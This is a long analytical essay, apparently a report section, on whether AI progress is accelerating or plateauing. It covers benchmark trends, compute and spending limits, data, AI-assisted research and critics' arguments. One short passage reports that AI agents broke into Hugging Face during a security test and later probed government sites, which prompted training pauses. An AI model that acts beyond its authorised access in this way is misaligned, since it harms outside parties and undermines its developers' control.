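Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more careful test of whether progress had sped up. The researchers used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. They fitted eight kinds of curve to each one and compared them in this way:

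1. Fit every curve to the early results only.
2. Use each curve to predict the results of the following six months, and record the errors.
3. Add the next result to the early data and repeat.
4. Prefer the curve with the smallest average error.

The test judges each curve on data it was not fitted to, so it gives better evidence than an in-sample comparison, where a curve can do well just by being flexible. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, described the data best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test can't establish the exact growth rate.

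WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, so progress on work that is harder to grade may not have accelerated.

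Epoch was looking for acceleration, not plateaus. None of its eight curves flattens at a ceiling, though one, a line with a single break, could in principle have shown a slowdown. Epoch's results are compatible with much of what Ge and colleagues believe. Both groups think reasoning training raised the growth rate, but they differ over what happens next. Epoch's best description of reasoning is a new, steeper line, while Ge and colleagues' two-part model represents it as an S-curve that should have reached its midpoint in June 2026.

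Some of the acceleration may come from the tests. When METR moved to its larger suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes most of the change to the choice of tasks, which lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The confidence intervals overlap, and horizons grow exponentially on either suite, but a difference that large is a reason not to read much into small changes in pace.

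### The limits of METR's task suite

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but its suite has few that the best models fail. Of the 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five of those and estimates the rest. METR therefore considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Near the top of the scale, one more success or failure on a long task can move the result by hours.

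The error bars were wide even before that. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that nobody should care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Opus 4.5 was then estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, and the author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

Tom Cunningham pointed out that if METR consistently misjudges how long the longest tasks take, it may also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. If those tasks take half as long as METR estimates, Opus 4.6's horizon would be about six hours, and the doubling time since GPT-4 would be 5.2 months instead of 4.5. That would remove some of the apparent acceleration, but growth would still be exponential.

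Longer tasks would fix the problem, but they are slow and expensive to make. Timing three people on each of 30 month-long tasks would take 90 months of expert work, even if every attempt succeeded. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while people usually do month-long work with colleagues and a manager who gives feedback. It is unclear how much of that help a model should get, and different choices could produce quite different trends.

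As of mid-August 2026, the last AI model METR had added to its chart was Mythos Preview, on 8 May. The two-part model's plateau would begin that summer, at time horizons the suite can't measure reliably, so the chart could not show whether horizons were flattening or still doubling.

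## Whether compute, data and money can keep growing

What developers put into AI is another guide to whether progress will slow. Models have improved because developers used more computation, more data and better algorithms every year, all of which cost money. If one of these inputs stops increasing or improving, progress could slow even if past test scores show no sign of it.

### Equal steps at multiplied cost

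The scaling law described earlier says that a language model's loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is training computation. Under such a power law, each equal reduction requires the developer to multiply the computation again. To halve the loss, the multiplier has to be

2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,000,000

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the same figure in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said developers had already halved the error once by using a million times as much computation, and a second halving would take another millionfold increase. He thought a third would probably be impossible. If computation grows fourfold a year, each halving takes ten years.

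This sounds worse for AI than it may be, because a small drop in loss can come with a large gain in what a model can do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use Epoch AI's data to relate computation to ECI scores:

gain in ECI = 6.5 × ln(growth in effective compute)

A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If training computation grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold and the ECI should rise by about 16 points, close to the 14 to 16 points a year that Epoch has measured recently. About nine of those 16 points come from computation and seven from algorithms, so steady progress on the index depends on both training computation and algorithmic efficiency continuing to multiply each year.

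### How fast the inputs are growing

| Input | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in training runs | 4- to 5-fold since 2010 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3-fold | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Computation per dollar | 1.5-fold | Genewein and colleagues |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold, 2023–2025 | Cunningham and colleagues |
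| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5- to 10-fold | Cunningham and colleagues |

The figure for training computation is less current than it looks because companies have disclosed little about models released since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* estimated that training computation was growing about fivefold a year and predicted that this growth would slow within two years.

Estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency vary the most. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they take the total improvement in AI models and subtract what extra computation explains. Any error in the computation estimates therefore affects the result. Researchers also differ in what they include, with some counting only the initial training on text and others counting everything done afterwards as well. Over four years, growth of 1.5 times a year would make algorithms about five times as efficient, while tenfold growth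 a year would make them 10,000 times as efficient.

Companies can enlarge their final training runs by diverting chips from experiments. In 2024 about 10% of OpenAI's research computation went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. OpenAI could in principle have made its final runs ten times larger without buying more chips, which is equivalent to about 20 months of growth at fourfold a year. But it would have had to give up the experiments that produce better algorithms.

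Electricity supply is harder to expand. If chips do 1.5 times as much work per watt each year, a guess based on the trend in price, then increasing computing power 3.3-fold a year would take 2.2 times as much electricity each year, or 23 times as much after four years. Local opposition is already a problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

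### The limit on spending

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan capital spending of $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Most of the money buys chips and data centres. The table extends the 77% growth rate and compares the resulting spending with a US economy of $30 trillion.

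| Year | Spending at 77% growth | Share of $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 2.4% |
| 2027 | $1.28 trillion | 4.3% |
| 2028 | $2.27 trillion | 7.6% |
| 2029 | $4.02 trillion | 13% |
| 2030 | $7.12 trillion | 24% |

The United States puts roughly a fifth of its output into all investment, including homes, roads and factories. If the four firms' spending kept growing at 77% a year, it would exceed that share of US output by 2030. Even if the economy grew by 5% a year, their spending would still be about 20% of output in 2030. The firms also build abroad, so US output doesn't strictly limit their spending, but it can't keep growing that fast until 2030 unless AI makes the whole economy grow at an unprecedented rate.

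A limit on the growth of compute, data or money matters much less to someone who expects AGI in 2028 than to someone who extends the same trend to 2035. Spending had not slowed by late 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and planned spending of $720–740 billion for the full year. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

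Paying for more computing power has become harder. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but were about $45 billion short a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that four firms lost $900 billion in market value after announcing their results, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to sell $85 billion of shares. But Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and the company says it can't meet demand for its data centres.

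Forecasts suggest that spending will keep growing in 2027, but more slowly. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies will spend up to $1.16 trillion, about 60% more than the four firms' 2026 plans. The estimate may cover more than four firms, in which case the true growth rate is lower.

Revenue could eventually replace investors' money. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, faster than the four firms' spending. But investors are paying for benefits that most customers have yet to see. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

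### What slower spending would do to capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the effect on METR's time horizons. Their argument has three steps:

1. A model's time horizon grows as a power of its effective compute.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need computation too.
3. When computation grows more slowly, algorithms therefore also improve more slowly, in the same proportion.

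Halving the growth rate of computation would then halve the growth rate of time horizons, so they would take twice as long to double. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth slows around 2028. On the existing trend, AI would complete tasks that take a person a month with 50% success in 2029. With the slowdown, that date moved to 2033. At 80% success, the delay was seven years.

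These delays are long partly because Whitfill and colleagues started from the older trend, in which horizons double every seven months. A slowdown delays only the progress still to be made when it begins. Suppose horizons double every four months, as recent estimates suggest, and the growth rate of compute halves at the start of 2028. Models would reach 50% success on month-long tasks in May 2027, before the slowdown. They would reach 80% success in about November 2028 instead of June 2028.

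If spending stopped growing, the outcome would depend on whether better algorithms need ever more computation. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, assumes they don't, and argues that cheaper hardware and better algorithms alone would multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years. The table applies both views to a trend that now doubles every four months.

| Assumption | Growth of computation | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Horizon doubles every |
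|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 4-fold | 3-fold | 4 months |
| Spending is flat, algorithms keep improving | 1.4-fold | 3-fold | 7 months |
| Spending is flat, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold | 16 months |

The evidence somewhat favours the bottom row. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many improvements seem to help only when developers also use more computation. Even so, none of the rows shows an upper limit.

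In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought larger models, more spending on running them, and a batch of new chips would keep progress going until then. The ECI's continued rise through September 2026 matches his forecast.

### Whether the data will run out

Developers also need enough text to train on. Cunningham and colleagues still use the 2022 "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues as the basic model of training. That study recommends enlarging a model and its training text in equal proportion, so a developer with four times the computation should use twice as much text. If computation quadrupled every year, a developer would need about a thousand times as much text after ten years, but the amount people write doesn't double every year.

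Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models, which range from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same collection of text. Whitfill and colleagues found that the gains levelled off somewhat at the top of a plot of time horizon against computation that included this family. The straight-line fit improved when they corrected for the mismatch between computation and text. With so few models this is only weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if extra computation is worth less without extra data.

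Developers can get more out of the text they have by filtering it, but Cunningham and colleagues think this gives only a one-time boost. They see more potential in data made for later stages of training, especially tasks for reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues likewise think developers may overcome a data shortage fairly smoothly by letting models learn from their own attempts in simulations and in the real world.

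Results from 2025 and 2026 support this for mathematics and programming. Ord objects that reinforcement learning needs a way to check each attempt. A model can generate a million business plans, but someone has to find out which ones work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could help design new training tasks. But a good training task needs much the same things as a good evaluation, and models did badly when METR asked them to design evaluations. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it.

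### AI that speeds up AI research

AI itself could make up for slower growth in the other inputs. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding tool. Cunningham and colleagues collect other figures from the companies:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
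- In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's human researchers 64% of the time. Claude models from 2025 had managed 50%.
- Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart that shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

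Most of these figures measure activity or spending rather than discoveries. A researcher can merge eight times as much code without learning eight times as much, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR measured results instead, using the speed-training competition mentioned earlier, in which people had by then achieved a 33-fold speed-up through 82 improvements. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and that the models made only small contributions. People had also found it hard, needing about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain.

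*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples but so far reach only the low branches. These robots speed up the harvest at first, then run out of fruit they can reach.

Economists have found similar diminishing returns in many fields. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) reports a finding by Bloom and colleagues (2020) that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad compares this decline to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. The industry sustained Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, by spending vastly more on research.

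Research effort in AI has been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, it would take less than three years to offset an 18-fold fall in research productivity. The study therefore gives a good reason to expect progress to stall only if funding runs out and AI can't supply the extra effort.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They multiply three quantities:

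gain = return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × 6.5

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is 1. Acceleration sustains itself if the gain exceeds 1, which then requires each ECI point to raise research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is no more than about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. If AI has since made staff four times as productive, each point added about 9% to their productivity (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087), and the gain is 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If AI has only doubled productivity, each point added about 4%.

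At a gain of 0.56, each improvement leads to a further improvement 56% as large, then to one 31% as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original improvement. Feedback with a gain below 1 could therefore more than double the pace of progress without becoming self-sustaining.

The conclusion also depends on the disputed growth rate of algorithms. The next table changes that figure and leaves the others alone.

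| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 6-fold | 9% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

If the fourfold benefit were real, the feedback would already be self-sustaining at the highest published estimate. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and expect the benefit per point to keep rising. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

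A year of fast progress would not show that AI improvement had become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold and notes that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback, for instance because companies bought more chips. Such feedback can also begin before anyone sees progress speed up.

### Pauses by choice

Developers can also choose to slow down. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents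 Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that in September, after further incidents, OpenAI stopped training its latest models altogether and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

A pause of a few weeks delays AGI by a few weeks at most, and less if competitors carry on. An open-ended pause could delay it as much as a shortage of chips. It would also make the trend harder to interpret, because if progress stalled in 2027, the cause could be either a limit to the methods or the companies' decision to wait.

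## Whether current methods lack something necessary

More computation, data and money won't produce AGI if current methods lack an ability that AGI needs. The local-maximum argument depends on the claim that they do, and critics of large language models have tried to identify the missing ability.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI until 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. Bouchard (2025) makes a more extreme forecast in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000.

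| Ability | What the critics claim | Who makes the claim | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning continually | A model stops learning when its training ends, so it can't get better at a job by doing it | Karpathy, Bouchard | A model that does a job much better after six months in it, without retraining by its developer |
| Learning from few examples | AI needs thousands of times as much practice as a person | Bouchard | A model that picks up an unfamiliar skill about as fast as a person does |
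| Handling novelty | Models succeed only on problems close to their training data | Marcus, Bouchard | Regular success on problems with no close precedent |
| Planning far ahead | Models can't break a distant goal into smaller goals and revise the plan when it fails | LeCun | A model that completes a months-long project from a short brief |
| Reliability | Models make too many mistakes to work unsupervised | Marcus, Karpathy | Error rates on long tasks as low as those of competent people |

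### Learning from experience and from few examples

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model can use anything in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, but it keeps nothing afterwards unless other software saves it. An employee who learns on Monday that a customer wants invoices in euros will remember it on Tuesday, but a model will need a saved note. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that a panel of 24 researchers counted the inability to learn continually among the main weaknesses of current AI, along with poor long-term planning and the lack of a structured memory for past events.

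Saved notes partly make up for this. They work well for facts and rules but less well for skills, which people usually acquire by practice and can't fully write down. Developers also have a reason not to let each copy of a model go on learning. They release new models every few months, and each new model would have to relearn what the old copy had learned about a company's work. Slow progress on continual learning may therefore reflect weak demand as well as a hard problem.

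Bouchard's main example of inefficient learning is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated recorded human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard assumes, very generously, that a professional player has spent 16 hours a day on the game from birth to the age of 35, or about 23 years of continuous play. On those figures, AlphaStar needed about 2,600 times as much practice as the player.

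That ratio is weak evidence about language models. AlphaStar had no knowledge outside StarCraft, whereas a person comes to the game already knowing what a wall or a retreat is. A language model also starts a new task with a great deal of knowledge, and can often follow the rules of a made-up game after reading them once. Developers can also spread the practice a skill requires over many copies of a model. If a skill took 2,600 times as much practice as a person needs, and 10,000 copies use it, the practice per copy is about a quarter of what a person needs.

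This works only for skills that AI can practise in bulk. Bouchard points out that few recordings of psychotherapy sessions exist, because patients want privacy, and that business negotiations are also private. A model can't get 60,000 years of therapy practice through self-play, since it would need a realistic patient to practise on.

Bouchard also argues that scaling can't make up for inefficiency, citing Toby Ord's calculation that developers would need five times the world's annual electricity generation to scale up reinforcement learning by as much again as they already had. Even then, the gain would be modest. But METR's time horizons rose from about five hours in November 2025, when Bouchard's essay appeared, to at least 16 hours the following spring, without anything like that amount of electricity. Developers evidently had ways to improve models other than the one Ord's calculation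 covers.

### Novelty and the ARC puzzles

In the same essay, Bouchard asked why language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field, despite having been trained on nearly everything written. Later work contradicts the premise of that question. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that software can check. OpenAI warns that the other results may contain errors, and a correct proof isn't necessarily interesting, but one sound new theorem is enough to refute the claim that there are none. Even so, models may rarely produce good new ideas in fields where software can't check the answer.

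Bouchard had also cited ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, as exposing a basic weakness. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with every cell correct. In an easy puzzle of this type, the rule might be to fill each row with the colour already in it, so a row with one red cell becomes entirely red. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are harder because they combine rules or make one rule depend on another. For example, a grey cell at the end of a row might mean that the row stays as it is.

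The puzzles need no specialist knowledge. ARC Prize keeps the ones it uses for official scores secret so that models can't memorise the answers. The human score is often given as 100%, but this only means that each puzzle was solved by at least one person.

In May 2025 leading models scored about 3% on the puzzles. Later that year, when the best systems were still below 30%, Bouchard argued that a judge could use the puzzles to expose any AI in a strict Turing test. By September 2026 the best score was 95%, according to OpenAI's own figures. Bouchard had said that a high score within a few years would show incremental progress towards AGI, but had never called the puzzles a test for it.

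In March 2026, ARC Prize released a harder successor, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. People can complete all the games, but the best of the leading models scored 0.5% at first. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day, because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game, carries out its moves, and determines what it can still see of earlier play. ARC Prize's Standard harness, designed to treat every company's models alike, produced the lower score. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which used features designed by OpenAI to control what stays in the model's context window as the record of a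 game gets longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) attributes the higher score to the harness.

The lower score is the right one for comparing models, but the higher one may be more relevant to whether AI lacks an ability, because AGI would be a whole system and not just a set of parameters. If better record-keeping can fix most of a model's failures at learning a new game, the model's fixed parameters are less of an obstacle than critics think. But these games are short, and keeping track of one is much easier than keeping track of what an employee learns in a year.

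### What a high score refutes

When a model passes a test that critics said it would fail, they can reply that the test was a poor measure of the ability in question. This reply can be reasonable even if it sounds like an excuse, because a low score on easy puzzles can be good evidence that an ability is missing even when a high score is poor evidence that it is present. For example, being unable to add two-digit numbers shows that someone isn't a mathematician, though many non-mathematicians can add them.

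Even with this reply, once models score 95%, critics can no longer use the old 3% as evidence about current systems and need to find a new failure. If they also said that the weakness was fundamental and that scaling would not fix it, a high score counts against that prediction, unless the developers changed their methods in some basic way.

Developers can also train for a type of puzzle without seeing the secret ones, by generating thousands of similar puzzles. One way to check for this is to look at scores on a new test before anyone has had time to prepare for it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles but only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. This is good evidence for the critics, because a general ability to handle novelty should have carried over better. However, the jump to 62.7% within six months is good evidence against a ceiling. Together, these results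 suggest that current methods can master most well-defined tests once developers concentrate on them, but that each new kind of task still takes deliberate work.

Progress that depends on developers preparing models for particular tasks could lead to AGI only if developers can keep up with the variety of tasks that people do. People can learn a new job without a laboratory spending six months preparing them for it. The scores models get when they first take an unfamiliar test would therefore be a better measure of their ability to handle new tasks than the scores they eventually reach.

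### Reliability over long tasks

The evidence on reliability still mostly favors the critics. The table extends the earlier calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 to required success rates above 80%.

| Required success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

The figures in the last rows are rough, because a small change in β moves them a lot and because some failures come from faulty tasks. But they show how much shorter the horizon can be when the required success rate is well above 50%. If horizons at every success rate doubled every four months, the 99% horizon would reach 12 hours about three years and eight months after the 50% horizon did. On that assumption, unreliability would delay AI that can work unsupervised but not prevent it. Nobody has measured whether the 99% horizon grows that fast.

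Small error rates matter because mistakes accumulate. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. The 99% system could also reach 90% by noticing and fixing nine out of ten of its mistakes, which is how people manage long projects despite making many errors.

Current systems don't yet seem good at this over long stretches of realistic work. On GDPx, the test of long professional tasks, the best system fully completed only 12% of the tasks. A system can do most of a task well and still fail by this standard, but an employer would have to find and fix whatever it got wrong.

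### Research questions without an answer key

The most detailed evidence on long-range planning comes from AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, wanted a test that models could not pass by improving a fixed score. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs too much from the data a model was built for.

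An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days. It had $3,000 to spend on running the model, graphics processors for experiments, and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

The engineering went better than expected. The agents repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix.

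The agents' research judgment was much worse. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets, and never fundamentally changed direction again. Both left more than half of their money for running the model unspent, even though neither paper met its agent's own standard. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

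A separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts over many rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that current AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case developers could use its judgments to train models to do research better. They add that the evidence can't confirm this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

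The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. It also had no human comparison, and many competent researchers would probably fail to write an acceptable paper in six days. NeurIPS rejects roughly three-quarters of submissions, and the original authors had worked on their questions for months. But lack of time can't explain why the agents stopped exploring after a few hours or left so much money unspent.

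The researchers repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and nearly all the same failures appeared. Neither model is still the newest. Kirgis and colleagues also say that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving measurable scores, which AI already does fairly well. If most of it is improving scores, AI could greatly speed up its own development without good research judgment.

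### What AI researchers think about scaling

Many AI researchers agree with the critics that something is missing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society based in the United States, asked its community how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI. In results published in March 2025, 76% said this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The question covered every current approach, although people often quote the result as a verdict on language models.

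The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. If the share for AGI was in that range, the 76% figure is based on answers from about 150 to 260 people, who were probably more interested in AGI than the other respondents.

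The survey is also old for this field. Reasoning models had existed for only a few months when it came out. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. That result already looks doubtful because neural networks have since done extremely well at difficult mathematics, though they may not reason as well as people in other areas. Sarma and colleagues add that experts' answers about AGI change substantially with the wording of the question.

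The report's chapter on robots is more optimistic and finds no intrinsic obstacle so far to intelligent robots with human-level abilities. Respondents who doubted current approaches could still expect a new one to produce AGI soon.

### How long a new paradigm might take

Scott Alexander takes up this point in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He grants for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and asks how long it would take to find something that could. His list of landmark advances runs as follows:

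- **1950s:** neural networks
- **1967:** networks with several layers
- **2010:** modern deep learning
- **2017:** the transformer, the design behind today's language models
- **2022:** chatbots trained on human feedback
- **2024:** models that reason step by step before answering

If current methods lack something necessary, the time to AGI depends on how large the missing advance is. In Alexander's account, LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, so it would take an advance about as large as the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which might take an advance as large as deep learning itself. Alexander estimates the wait for each advance by applying the Lindy rule to the time since the transformer or deep learning appeared. Under that rule, the wait has a 25% chance of being less than a third of the elapsed time and a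 25% chance of being more than three times the elapsed time.

| Size of advance needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Deep learning | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

Alexander emphasises the early dates and concludes that even people who think a new paradigm is necessary can't rule out AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. That follows from the rule, but so do the dates in the last column, which he doesn't give. A 50-year wait for an advance as large as deep learning is also reasonably likely under the rule.

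The gaps between his landmarks give another estimate. If the first landmark dates from 1958, when Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, the gaps are 9, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. If advances arrive at random at a constant average rate, the chance of another within four years is 1 − exp(−4/g), where g is the average gap.

| Advances counted | Average gap | Chance of another within four years |
|---|---|---|
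| All six | 13.2 years | 26% |
| All except those of 2022 and 2024 | 19.7 years | 18% |
| Only those since 2010 | 4.7 years | 58% |

The choice of advances therefore changes the answer by a factor of three. A sceptic could fairly say that chatbots and step-by-step reasoning were refinements of the transformer, not new paradigms. Someone else could add backpropagation, which caught on in the 1980s and would split the 43-year gap in two. The list also includes only advances that led to today's language models, which Alexander could identify in hindsight. The next advance might fix continual learning but leave planning no better, so AGI might need several.

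A new method also takes time to develop. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks most of that time went into building larger models, and companies now have the computing power to scale up a promising idea quickly. He also argues that companies have little reason to look for a new paradigm while scaling still works. If it stopped working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they tried out existing proposals, and then progress would resume where it had stopped.

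The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a new method would quickly replace current ones. Neural networks took decades to replace symbolic AI, though partly because computers were slow. Companies might also have to fund a new method for years while it performed worse than language models on every benchmark.

Even with these objections, Alexander's estimate is hard to reconcile with extreme confidence that AGI is far away. By the Lindy rule, the chance of an advance as large as the transformer by the end of 2032 is about 40%. Bouchard believes the chance of AGI by then is below 1 in 1,000, which would require such an advance to have less than a 1 in 400 chance of leading to AGI in time. If the rule is far too optimistic and the chance of the advance is only 10%, its chance of leading to AGI in time would still have to be below 1 in 100.
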